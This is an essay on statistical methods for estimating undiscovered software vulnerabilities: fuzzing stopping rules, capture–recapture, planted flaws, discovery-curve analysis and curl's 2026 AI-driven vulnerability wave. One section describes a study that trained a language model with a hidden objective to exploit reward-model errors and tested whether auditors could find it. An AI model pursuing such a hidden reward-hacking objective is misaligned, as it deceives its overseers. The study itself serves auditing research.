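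Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, looked much better, with 16 fuzzers and about 60% coverage. Ubuntu's document viewer, Evince, uses Poppler for PDFs and DjVuLibre for an older format called DjVu. Evince came with DjVuLibre by default, but the OSS-Fuzz build didn't include it. The GitHub researcher found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, and a colleague showed that an attacker could use it to run code on a victim's computer as soon as they opened a malicious file. Poppler's coverage figure didn't reflect this risk because the flaw was in a separate library.

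Exiv2 reads and writes the information stored with photographs, such as the date and camera settings. Fuzzing uncovered several vulnerabilities after Exiv2 joined OSS-Fuzz, but other researchers were still reporting new ones more than three years later. GitHub attributes this to a common habit of testing the code that reads files and neglecting the code that writes them. Bugs in the writing code can also be dangerous, though less obviously than bugs in reading a stranger's file, because websites and desktop programs write image data automatically when they convert files or make thumbnails.

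A fuzzer can run every line of a function and still miss a bug in it. GitHub gives an example of a web server function that ran 1,910 times during fuzzing without a failure. The function divides by a number that becomes zero only when one field in the request equals 4,312. The fuzzer had already covered every line, so coverage could not guide it toward that value. Testers can make a fuzzer treat different ranges of a value as new behaviour, but they have to choose which values are worth the effort.

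Fuzzers also miss flaws because they limit the size and duration of each test. One flaw in libxml2 needs an input larger than two gigabytes, while AFL's usual limit is one megabyte. A flaw in Poppler appears only after a counter passes about four billion and returns to zero. The demonstration attack on it took 12 hours, but fuzzers typically allow each input a few milliseconds.

Finally, a fuzzer may trigger a flaw that its detectors can't detect. GitHub doesn't attribute any of its three main cases to this problem. But a fuzzer that checks only for crashes and memory errors would have missed the plexus-utils flaw, because the library wrote the file in the wrong folder and kept running normally.

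### What new harnesses found in old projects

If a fuzzer has stopped finding new bugs because few are left in the program, a new harness shouldn't find many either. AI models can now write harnesses cheaply, so people have been able to test this on many projects at once.

Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reports that AI-written or AI-improved harnesses found 26 new vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was in OpenSSL, which GitHub uses as an example of thorough fuzzing. The flaw had probably been there for two decades, and Google believes the existing harnesses could never have found it. The new harnesses also reached over 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects.

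Not all of the finds came from new coverage. In cJSON, a library for reading and writing JSON, an AI-written harness found a vulnerability in a function that already had a human-written harness. Google explains that the same lines of code can behave differently under different settings and program states.

Existing harnesses can also contain mistakes that hide flaws. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that checked 586 harnesses from 70 OSS-Fuzz projects and reported 53 defects, such as harnesses that called a library's functions incorrectly or kept data from one input to the next. Maintainers confirmed 45 of them. Two of the repairs exposed flaws in the libraries, including one in OpenSSL that had been there for more than 25 years.

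The same system then wrote 115 new harnesses for 23 projects, most of which were already in OSS-Fuzz. Sheng and colleagues submitted 42 bug reports in total. Developers had fixed or confirmed 29, rejected two, and not yet decided on the other 11.

One part of this work closely resembles a clean round. On four projects, 14 of the new fuzzers had found no crash. Sheng and colleagues reran them with better starting inputs, which another tool had generated for each target, and found five more bugs. The original runs had no sample inputs, and without them a fuzzer is very unlikely to produce something as structured as a valid web request. The programs and harnesses were the same, so the earlier lack of crashes had more to do with the starting inputs than with the code.

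More harnesses don't always find more flaws. The system ranked targets by how dangerous their code looked, and Sheng and colleagues normally used the top five in each project. When they tried the next five targets in each of five projects where the top targets had contained bugs, the 25 extra harnesses found no new memory-safety flaws. AI-written harnesses also raise false alarms. Of 81 crashes in the main experiment, the system traced 44 to harness mistakes, which it corrected before anyone reported a bug.

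Less detailed results support the same conclusion. FuzzingBrain (2026), a blog about the same four-principles method, reports 472 harnesses for Google's Chromium browser and its libraries in two weeks. These led to 30 vulnerability reports, and developers had acknowledged 16 of them by the end of April. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) found memory errors in several projects, including Exiv2, although developers had already fixed most of these errors.

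None of this work measured what the old harnesses would have found with the same extra time and attention. But flaws that survived 20 and 25 years in heavily fuzzed code are hard to explain as bad luck.

### A procedure for stopping

The team should choose one build and write down the harnesses, starting inputs, crash detectors and limits on input size and running time. It should also choose an acceptable discovery probability before it sees any results. It can judge what is acceptable by estimating how many discoveries attackers could make in a given time. If attackers could plausibly run 1,000 inputs a second for a month, they could try about 2.6 billion inputs. At a discovery probability of one in 100 million, they could expect about 26 discoveries. Most would probably be harmless, but the team can't assume that all would be.

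Before the long run, the team should list the code that an attacker's data can reach, including other libraries and the code that writes files, and check that the fuzzer reaches it too. The GitHub researcher aims to cover more than 90% of the code before trying anything more elaborate. That figure comes from one person's experience, and the uncovered code could still include the part that matters most. The team can also test the fuzzer by putting a patched flaw back into a test copy of the program. If the fuzzer can't find it, the team should improve the setup before concluding anything from a lack of crashes.

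The fuzzer then runs until discoveries become rare. Shirai and colleagues cite research recommending at least 24 hours and an industry report recommending at least a week, ideally 30 days. The team can track the share of inputs that reached something no other input reached. This share is useful for spotting a slowdown, but adaptive bias makes it too unreliable to justify stopping.

The team can get a better measurement by freezing the fuzzer. They stop it from saving new seeds, switch off any mutations that follow a fixed order, and run a large new batch of random inputs. The share of inputs that reach something new is a direct estimate of the discovery probability at the moment of freezing. If none of the n inputs in the batch reaches anything new, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n. A bound of one in 100 million needs 300 million inputs, which take about three and a half days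 at 1,000 a second, or just over five hours on 16 such machines. If some inputs reach something new, the team adds them to the seeds and unfreezes the fuzzer.

The frozen measurement still can't show what the fuzzer would find from starting inputs it doesn't have. So before calling the round clean, the team should change at least one part of the setup, such as the starting inputs, a harness or the detectors, and run the fuzzer again. New starting inputs are often the cheapest change; Sheng and colleagues spent about $100 per project on theirs.

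Some results should make the team delay stopping, even if the discovery probability is already low.

| Warning sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage drops suddenly | A broken build or harness | Repair it and discard the results since the drop |
| Code that attackers can reach never runs | A missing harness, or a library left out of the build | Write a harness or correct the build |
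| Discoveries surge after a quiet period | The fuzzer has got past an obstacle, such as a check on the file's format | Keep running and measure again later |
| Many inputs hit the time limit | Slow code, or a flaw that takes longer to appear | Rerun a sample with a much longer limit |
| Repeated runs reach different code | Each run is too short, or gets stuck in a different place | Combine the seeds and continue |
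| A small change to the setup quickly finds a flaw | The old setup was exhausted, but the program was not | Patch the flaw and repeat the whole procedure with the new setup |

GitHub knows of no effective way to fuzz for flaws that need very large inputs or take hours to trigger, and recommends other techniques, including manual code review. If such flaws matter for the product, the team should plan that work from the start, because a long fuzzing run that finds nothing doesn't replace it.

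## Estimating the number of flaws left from overlapping audits and planted flaws

A manual code review or an AI scan produces only a list of findings, not the millions of records that a fuzzer does. One list can't show how much the auditor missed. But if two auditors search the same program separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many flaws neither found. A team can also plant its own flaws in the program and count how many the auditors find.

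### Two lists and their overlap

Suppose auditor A finds 30 flaws, auditor B finds 24, and 12 flaws are on both lists. B found 12 of A's 30 flaws, or 40%. If B was just as likely to find the flaws that A missed, B's 24 flaws are about 40% of all the flaws in the program, so the total is about 60. Together the auditors found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws, so about 18 are still unfound.

If two auditors find n₁ and n₂ flaws and m are on both lists, the estimated total number of flaws is n₁n₂/m. This method is called capture–recapture, and biologists use it to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then count how many in the next catch are marked.

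With small numbers the formula gives a slightly high estimate on average, and it fails if the lists have no flaws in common, because m is then zero. Chapman's correction, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, addresses both problems and gives 58.6 here. The usual 95% range is about 42 to 75 flaws in total, so between 0 and 33 could be left. If the lists had no flaws in common, the correction would give 774, which would suggest only that the total is probably large.

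Both auditors have to search the same version. If the team patches A's findings before B starts, B can't find them again and the overlap disappears. Someone also has to match the two lists and remove false alarms. If six of A's 30 findings are false alarms that B didn't report, the correct estimate is 24 × 24/12 = 48, not 60. If instead B describes three of the shared flaws so differently that nobody notices the match, the estimate rises from 60 to 80.

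### When two auditors work like one

The calculation also assumes that the auditors are independent, so that A finding a flaw makes B no more or less likely to find it. Suppose instead that both run the same scanning tool, and 20 flaws are on both lists. The estimate falls to 30 × 24/20 = 36. The auditors have found 34 different flaws, so only two seem to be left. If the program really has 60 flaws, 26 are left. Sharing a tool also meant that the auditors found 34 flaws instead of 42.

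A team that records which findings came from the tool can partly correct for this. Suppose the tool found 18 of the 20 shared flaws. Working by hand, A found 12 others and B found six, two of which A also found. That gives an estimate of 12 × 6/2 = 36 flaws outside the tool's findings, or 54 in all, with 20 still to be found. This estimate is very rough because it relies on an overlap of only two flaws, but it is much closer than the first one.

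Repeated AI scans can mislead in the same way. Suppose two runs of one AI model find 100 flaws between them and each finds 91, a typical share for the most consistent model in the earlier comparison of 24 configurations. The runs share 82 flaws, so the formula estimates a total of 101, and the two runs appear to have found 99% of them. But even the best configuration in that comparison found only about 60% of the flaws found by all 24 combined.

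Auditors who divide the work cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If A mostly reads the file-parsing code and B mostly reads the network code, they might share only four findings, and the estimate would rise to 180.

### Flaws that are hard for everyone

Even when auditors share no tools, their findings will overlap too much if some flaws are easier to find than others, because both will tend to find the easy ones. Take the earlier program with 20 easy flaws, which each auditor has a 50% chance of finding, and ten hard ones, which each has a 1% chance of finding. Each auditor finds about ten flaws, and about five are on both lists. The estimated total is therefore about 20, which is roughly the number of easy flaws alone. The auditors have found about 15 between them, so the estimate implies that about five are left, when there are actually about 15, including the ten hard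 ones.

If both auditors have the same chance p of finding a given flaw, but p varies between flaws, the estimate is about N/(1 + c²), where N is the true number of flaws and c is the standard deviation of p divided by its mean. When c is 1, the estimate is half the true number. A team can't measure c directly from its findings, because it will have missed most of the flaws with the lowest p.

The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound on the number of flaws left that allows for some flaws being harder to find than others. Suppose two equally skilled auditors each have probability p of finding a given flaw, where p varies from flaw to flaw. The expected number of flaws that both miss is the sum of (1 − p)² over all flaws, the expected number that exactly one finds is the sum of 2p(1 − p), and the expected number that both find is the sum of p². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the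 first sum is at least the square of the second divided by four times the third. So if f₁ flaws were found by exactly one auditor and f₂ by both, the estimated minimum number left is f₁²/(4f₂).

In the first example, 30 flaws are on only one list and 12 are on both, so the minimum is 30²/48, or about 19. This is slightly more than the basic estimate of 18 because Chao's bound treats the auditors as equally skilled, and A found more than B. With t auditors, the bound is f₁²/(2f₂) multiplied by (t − 1)/t. For a fuzzer with millions of inputs, that factor is practically 1, so the bound reduces to the previous section's formula for unseen behaviours.

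With two auditors, the basic estimate is best treated as a minimum, and the true number can be much higher. When the auditors shared a tool, Chao's bound would have been about two remaining flaws, but there were 26.

Teams that patch after every search need a different formula. Aggarwal and Singh describe one, the removal method, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*. If two equally thorough searches find n₁ and then n₂ flaws, and the first batch is removed before the second search, the estimated number at the start is n₁²/(n₁ − n₂). Finding 80 flaws and then 60 would imply 320 at the start and 180 left after both batches are removed.

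Uneven difficulty biases this estimate just as much. In the program with 20 easy and ten hard flaws, the first round finds about 10.1 flaws and the second about 5.1, which again gives an estimate of about 20 rather than the true 30. The estimate is also unstable when the second round finds almost as many flaws as the first. Finding 80 and then 75 implies 1,280 flaws at the start, while finding 80 and then 78 implies 3,200.

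Aggarwal and Singh, who work for the bug bounty company HackerOne, use the method to argue that software has far more flaws than older searches suggested. In their example, an AI system finds 800 flaws and then 720, which implies a total of 8,000. They made up these figures to illustrate the formula, so the 8,000 isn't evidence for their claim, though the claim may be right.

### Tests on documents with known defects

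Measuring the method's error requires knowing the true number of defects. Eick and colleagues, who first used capture–recapture in software inspections in the early 1990s, didn't have that number, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors' intuition agreed with the estimates, but this is weak support because the inspectors hadn't seen the missing defects either.

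*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used better data, from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Software professionals had separately read requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Each document contained 15 to 29 known defects, which were real mistakes made during its development that the experimenters had put back. Six to eight people read each document, so Briand and colleagues could form every possible team of two or more readers and compare each team's estimate with the true number of defects.

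The estimates were usually too low. The table gives the median error for three ways of doing the calculation. The second makes the same assumptions as the basic formula.

| Assumption | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| All defects equally hard, all inspectors equally skilled | −36% | −28% |
| All defects equally hard, inspectors differ in skill | −45% | −34% |
| Defects differ in difficulty, inspectors equally skilled | −52% | −28% |

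For a document with 29 defects, an error of −45% means an estimate of 16. If the two inspectors had found 13 defects, they would think that three were left when 16 were left.

Chao's estimators were closer on average but occasionally far off. With three inspectors, the worst estimate was 15 times the true number. Briand and colleagues concluded that no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more experienced inspectors, they recommended a jackknife estimator, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. It uses the number of defects found by exactly one inspector, by exactly two, and so on.

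A team can't rely on the error rate from past audits to correct the estimate from the next one. Briand and colleagues tested this kind of correction, using the errors on the other documents to scale each document's estimate. If estimates were typically 45% too low, for example, each would be divided by 0.55. With two inspectors, the correction removed most of the error on average but roughly tripled the variance. Estimates that had been about right became far too high, and many that had been far too low stayed too low.

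Other tests gave similar results, with some exceptions. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had people look for planted spelling and grammar mistakes, and the basic method again gave too low a total. Separating the mistakes that many readers found from those that few found improved the estimate. In a later experiment on C programs, Runeson and Wohlin got estimates that were consistently too high, because the inspectors had already found nearly all the defects and the basic estimate can never be lower than the number found.

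*Evaluation of capture-recapture models* tested the method on requirements documents from a university project course, using defects that had not been planted. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second, but they still helped in deciding whether to inspect again. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues found in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that the field lacked practical experience with these methods. Inspectors' own judgment may also be worth recording. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors estimated the share of defects they had found, with a median error of zero.

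All this evidence comes from people reading documents or short programs for ordinary mistakes. Security flaws probably vary more in how hard they are to find, since some appear only under a rare combination of conditions that few auditors would think of. The downward bias could well be larger for them.

### How often strangers find the same flaw

Public records of security flaws also contain some overlap, because two people sometimes report the same flaw independently. In the first example, B found 40% of A's flaws, so we estimated that B had found 40% of all the flaws. Similarly, if outsiders rediscover 10% of a group's flaws in a year, they have found roughly 10% of all the flaws of that kind, provided the two searches are independent.

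*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted those that at least two parties had reported.

| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
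| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Ablon and Bogart (2017) found a lower figure in the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. They obtained data on more than 200 exploits for unpatched flaws, which a private group had collected over 14 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the collection. The share was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years.

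One reason for the difference is that the studies covered different flaws. RAND's collection came from skilled researchers who wanted working exploits of the kind a government might use, while Herr and colleagues included any serious flaw that people had reported to the developer. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws from public researchers and use different techniques, such as manual analysis instead of fuzzing. The studies also counted matches differently. RAND counted a match only when a privately held flaw became public. Herr and colleagues counted one whenever two parties reported the same flaw to its developer, even if one report came from the developer's own fuzzer.

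Both studies miss some matches. RAND couldn't count a match if another group had found the same flaw and kept it secret. Once a patch is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues could only count duplicates that arrived before then. Someone connected with OpenSSL told them that open-source projects may release a patch within seven days, which could help explain OpenSSL's low duplicate rate. Poor records could also help explain it. Two groups found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but the project credited only one.

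These differences greatly affect any estimate of the total. If outsiders report 100 serious flaws in a product in a year, a rediscovery rate of 21.9% would imply about 460 flaws in all, 12.7% would imply about 790, and 5.76% would imply about 1,740. A low rate can also mean that developers patched quickly.

The records are more useful as evidence that some flaws are easier to find than others. If every Chrome flaw had the same chance of attracting duplicate reports, about 6% of the flaws with at least one duplicate would have had two or more, but about 20% did. For Firefox and Android, the figure was about 30%, against an expected 7% and 12%. One flaw had 11 duplicates. Flaws with more duplicates may have stayed unpatched for longer, but Herr and colleagues also suggest that they are easier to find. Figures from Bugcrowd, another bug bounty company, support this. People rediscovered 16.9%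 of its most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two levels of severity. A team with enough findings should therefore make a separate estimate for each type or severity of flaw.

Since then, AI tools have made reporters less independent. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) says curl now receives duplicates because more than one person runs the same tools. Published duplicate rates for such reports are hard to find, and older rates are a poor guide. If a shared tool raised a project's duplicate rate from 12.7% to 50%, capture–recapture would cut the estimated number of flaws by about three-quarters, even if nobody had fixed a flaw.

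There may not be a fixed total to estimate. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern deployed software always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities. An estimate can still be useful for one version and one type of flaw, but it doesn't cover types that neither auditor looked for.

### Planting flaws on purpose

Planting flaws, or seeding, avoids the need for a second auditor. Suppose a team hides 50 flaws in a program, and an auditor finds 40 of them, along with 16 natural ones. The auditor found 80% of the planted flaws. If the auditor also found 80% of the natural flaws, the program had 16/0.8 = 20 natural flaws, and four are left.

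According to Briand and colleagues, Mills proposed using planted flaws to estimate the number of flaws left in 1972. The mathematics is the same as in capture–recapture, with the planted flaws in place of the marked animals. A year later, Basin used a second tester's findings instead of planted flaws.

The method depends on the planted flaws being as hard to find as the natural ones. Musa and colleagues objected in 1984 that planted defects are much easier to find. If the auditor in the example finds 80% of planted flaws but only 40% of natural ones, the program had 40 natural flaws, and 24 are left instead of the estimated four.

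An overall rate can also obscure the fact that an auditor misses most flaws of one type. Suppose the auditor finds 38 of 40 planted memory errors but only two of ten planted mistakes in access rules. The overall rate is still 80%. If the 16 natural findings are 14 memory errors and two access mistakes, the estimated totals for the two types are about 15 and ten. That leaves about nine flaws unfound, nearly all of them access mistakes.

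Planting more flaws also makes the estimate more precise. Finding 40 out of 50 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 66% to 90%, or between 18 and 24 natural flaws. Finding eight out of ten is compatible with a rate of 44% to 97%, or between 16 and 36 natural flaws. Both ranges would be wider if they allowed for chance variation in the number of natural flaws found.

Planted flaws are especially useful when a round is clean, because capture–recapture gives no estimate when both lists are empty. An auditor who finds 40 of 50 planted flaws has shown roughly an 80% chance of finding a flaw of that kind. The chance of missing a single natural flaw of that kind is then about 20%, and the chance of missing three is under 1% if the auditor finds or misses each one independently. By the earlier Bayesian calculation, the clean round cuts the odds that one such flaw remains, compared with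 none, by a factor of five.

A team can make planted flaws realistic by putting back flaws it has already patched, as the experimenters did with the NASA documents. It should choose flaws found by someone other than its current adversary, such as a customer, an attacker or an outside researcher. The adversary will probably find most of its earlier discoveries again, which would make its detection rate look too high. An AI model may also find a well-known flaw because its training data described it. If the program is open source, an auditor who can compare it with the public version will see the planted flaws immediately, so the team has to block that comparison.

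### Planted flaws in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, used planted flaws to test AI systems that find and patch vulnerabilities on their own. In the 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 planted flaws, patched 15, and found one real bug in the database SQLite3 (DARPA, 2024). In the 2025 final, they found 54 planted flaws, patched 43, and found 18 real flaws, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

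The share of planted flaws found rose from 37% to 77%, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). The 77% is 54 out of the 70 known flaws listed in *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Aggarwal and Singh give 86%, which matches 54 divided by the 63 challenges in DARPA's account. 77% is the better figure here because it is a share of the planted flaws, not of the challenges. It combines the results of all seven finalists, so a company that uses only one of these systems may find a smaller share.

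Applying a planted-flaw rate to natural flaws can give far too low an estimate, as the semifinal results show. The systems found 37% of the planted flaws and one real one, which would imply fewer than three real flaws in all, or at most about a dozen after allowing for chance. That isn't credible for so much code, which included the Linux kernel, the web server nginx and SQLite.

One reason may be the competition's rules, which credited a system with finding a flaw only if it supplied an input that crashed the program through a harness. The planted flaws therefore had to be reachable through a harness and cause a visible crash, and many natural flaws meet neither condition. The 37% and 77% figures are good evidence of how much the systems improved at finding flaws like the planted ones, but they don't reliably indicate how many other flaws were in the code.

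### A hidden objective in a language model

A team can also plant a flaw in an AI model through training. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They taught the model which behaviours reward models favour, and it learned to produce them, including some that its own training had never rewarded. Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective.

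Three of the four teams found the planted flaw, using methods that included searching the training data, provoking unusual behaviour, and analysing the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers. This suggests that access to the training data and weights matters a great deal, though four teams are too few to separate its effect from differences in skill or luck.

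Three successes out of four are consistent with a detection probability anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also looked for the same planted objective, so the result can't show how well they would detect others. To estimate what a model audit misses, researchers would need many models with different planted objectives, and some with none to measure false alarms.

### Which method to use

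Capture–recapture works best when several independent auditors search the same version and each finds dozens of flaws. Four auditors are much better than two. In a small security audit, one match more or less can change the estimate greatly. If one auditor finds five flaws and another finds four, the estimated total is ten when they have two flaws in common, but 20 when they have one. The auditors should use different tools, work without seeing each other's findings, and record how they found each flaw. A later section discusses how far different methods produce independent results.

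Planted flaws are the better choice when the auditors find few or no flaws, or when they all rely on the same AI model. Planting takes more preparation, and the team has to keep the planted flaws out of the released product. A team can combine the methods by planting flaws before two audits. If the auditors overlap on the planted flaws far more than expected if their findings were independent, their overlap on the natural flaws is probably too high as well, which would make the capture–recapture estimate too low.

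Capture–recapture has a further problem with attacks on an AI model's safeguards, because it is hard to tell when two attacks use the same flaw. Suppose one red team finds 30 successful prompts and another finds 24. If only identical prompts count as a match, there may be no overlap, and Chapman's correction gives a total of 774. If the teams group their prompts by technique, one might have eight techniques and the other seven, with six in common. The basic estimate is then about nine, the number they have already found. The estimate of flaws left can therefore range from almost none to hundreds, depending on how the teams group the same attacks. Planting specific behaviours avoids this problem, because the team decides in advance what counts as finding each one.

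## Reading the discovery record over time: vulnerability data, curl and Firefox

Capture–recapture and planted flaws both take planning, but almost every project already has a dated list of reported flaws. When that list grows more slowly from year to year, the flaws may be running out, but people may also be searching less or using tools that have already found everything they can.

### When a curve levels off

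A reliability-growth curve plots the total number of flaws found against the time spent looking. Engineers fit a formula to the curve to see where it levels off. In one common formula, the Goel–Okumoto model, the expected number of flaws found by time t is a(1 − e^(−bt)), where a is the total number of flaws and b is the rate at which testers find each one. Subtracting the number found so far from a gives the number left.

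The answer depends heavily on the choice of formula. Suppose a project has found 40 flaws after one year, 64 after two, 80 after three and 93 after four. A Goel–Okumoto curve with a = 112 and b = 0.44 stays within about two flaws of every figure. The logarithmic curve 58 × ln(1 + t), of a type that Musa and Okumoto proposed, does too, but it never levels off. Under the first curve, 19 flaws are left, while under the second, testers will find another 84 by year 20 and more after that.

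Unmeasured effort is a bigger problem. The time in these formulas should be time spent searching, but a public list has only calendar dates. Here are two invented projects.

| Quarter | Project A: hours | Project A: finds | Project B: hours | Project B: finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 2 | 500 | 20 | 500 | 12 |
| 3 | 250 | 10 | 2,000 | 30 |

Project A's testers find half as many flaws each quarter, but they also work half as many hours, so their rate stays at four flaws per 100 hours. Nothing in the record suggests that the flaws are running out, even though a curve fitted to the running total levels off at 80. In project B, the number of flaws found more than doubles in the last quarter, but the rate falls from 3.3 to 2.4 to 1.5 per 100 hours. B's figures come from an imaginary program with 100 equally hard-to-find flaws, of which only about 25 are left.

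An open-source project can't record the hours or computing costs of outsiders' searches the way a company can for its own rounds. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, writes that countless people and AI systems probe curl's code every day, and that the project can't say how many there are or who they are.

### Two studies of old vulnerability records

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla (2004) asked whether finding and patching flaws was making software noticeably better. He used ICAT, a public vulnerability database run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. He grouped flaws by when they had entered the software, and also looked at individual operating systems such as Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If the flaws were running out, reports about each group should have become rarer as the software aged.

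Rescorla found little sign that the rate of discovery fell over time, and he could not rule out from the data that it stayed constant over long periods. He argued that if the rate was constant, there was little reason to think that finding and disclosing flaws reduced the total cost of intrusions.

That does not show that flaws never run out. A slow decline is hard to detect in noisy data, and a vulnerability database doesn't reliably record when a flaw first appeared, because people often list only the versions they have checked. More people may also have started looking for flaws, which would hide a decline, as it did in project B.

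*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) used better dates. It covered seven and a half years and fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code. Ozment and Schechter traced each reported flaw through the source code to the version that introduced it, which let them separate the original code, present when the study began, from everything added later.

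The original code still made up 61% of OpenBSD at the end of the study, and 62% of the reported flaws had been there from the start. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that people reported flaws in the original code less often over time, but the decline was slow. These flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, and the true figure would be longer if some had not yet been found.

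Neither study measured how hard people were searching, so OpenBSD's original flaws could have seemed to run out because researchers moved on to newer code. The OpenBSD result is still the more convincing of the two because Ozment and Schechter carefully dated the flaws. Their method is also worth copying because it counts only the flaws in a fixed body of old code. New code keeps bringing new flaws, so a project's total can stay level for years while its old code steadily improves.

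### The age of newly found flaws

In April 2026, curl's lead developer suggested another sign to watch, the age of flaws when they are found. Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, reasoned that if AI tools could find almost every flaw, they would soon run out of old ones. Only recent mistakes would then be left to fix, so that age should fall towards zero. The curl project works out when each vulnerability entered the code, and Stenberg plotted the average and median ages. Neither had started to fall, nor had the rate of bug fixes. He concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs, but noted that one project is very weak statistical evidence.

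The age of the flaws found has an advantage over a simple count. If twice as many people start searching with the same tools, the number of finds roughly doubles at first, but the mix of old and new flaws stays about the same.

The average age of discovered flaws also reacts slowly. Suppose developers add ten flaws a year and each stays hidden for eight years on average. In the long run the program has about 80 hidden flaws, and people find ten a year. Then new tools make every flaw four times as easy to find. The discovery rate jumps to 40 a year, but the average age is still eight years because the flaws come from the same backlog. Two years later the rate has dropped by almost half, to 21 a year, while the average age is still about 7.2 years. After five years the average age is about 4.6 years. A project whose tools have just become much better should therefore expect to find many old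 flaws at first, and to see the average age fall later.

The age of the whole collection, which Stenberg plotted, changes even more slowly. By the end of April curl had published 188 vulnerabilities. If their average age was eight years and the next 18 were all one year old, the overall average would fall only to 7.4. It is better to plot each release's new finds separately. In his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (26 June 2026) proposed watching the median age of newly reported flaws, but the figures he gave, a median of over six years and an average of over eight, were still for the whole collection. He was convinced that the wave of reports would end, but didn't know whether it would take six months or four years.

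Even if the median age of newly found flaws fell to zero, that wouldn't prove the old ones were gone. If no current tool can find the old flaws that remain, discoveries will eventually include only recent ones, and the median age will drop. A later tool could then start finding flaws that are decades old.

### curl in 2026

Both signs were tested that year, because curl's developers had several AI tools and a growing number of outsiders had others.

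| Release | Date | Vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 8.19.0 | 11 March | 4 |
| 8.20.0 | 29 April | 8 |
| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 18 |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 9 |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 24 |
| 8.24.0 | due 9 December | 19 pending on 5 December |

In March, the first wave seemed to be over. The two previous releases had each contained about 400 bug fixes, which Stenberg attributed mainly to new AI code analysers, but the March release had 264. Stenberg (13 March 2026) wrote in *Daniel's week* that three AI tools, from the security companies AISLE and ZeroPath and from OpenAI, seemed to have reported most of the problems they could find in the existing code. He compared them with the code analysers of 15 years earlier and the fuzzers of ten years earlier, which had also produced a burst of finds before the rate returned to normal. He was describing what those tools could find, not how many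 flaws were left. One of the four vulnerabilities in that release had been in the code for almost 25 years.

By late April, curl was receiving security reports at about double the 2025 rate, although it had stopped paying rewards for them in February. About 15–16% of the reports were real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common. Stenberg predicted that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026.

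The Mythos scan in May found one low-severity vulnerability and about twenty other bugs. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the earlier tools. He wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that new problems were slowly getting harder to find because the first tools had more bugs to catch, and easier ones. But he expected more to come, and reports were still arriving as he drafted the post.

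In June, curl published a record 18 vulnerabilities with one release. Part of the work behind them was a week-long review by a Trail of Bits engineer, in cooperation with OpenAI, which produced 22 issues and one confirmed vulnerability. In *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (12 June 2026) reported that curl would publish more vulnerabilities in half a year than in 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined.

New findings then seemed to stop. On 24 August, nine days before the next release, Stenberg posted that only three vulnerabilities were pending. Mythos could find no more, and OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort (2026) quotes these posts in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* and describes how AISLE then ran its own system on curl and submitted 29 reports. By 28 August, ten vulnerabilities were pending, six of them from AISLE.

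On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a much more serious flaw, found with the company's new OSS Scanner. When curl uploaded a file over HTTP/2, a malicious server could interrupt the transfer so that curl used memory it had already freed. Under rare conditions the server could then run its own code on the user's machine. In *A UAF turned RCE* (2026), Stenberg rates the flaw high but not critical because a successful attack would require so many conditions to be met at once, and the most likely result was a crash. Curl had published only two other high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

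The developers cut the release cycle from eight weeks to six to get the fix out. By 9 October they had 24 vulnerabilities pending, another record, and Stenberg saw no real sign that the wave would end soon. Two days after the release they had confirmed five more, and by 24 October that count had reached 13. They received about ten new reports a day for part of that time.

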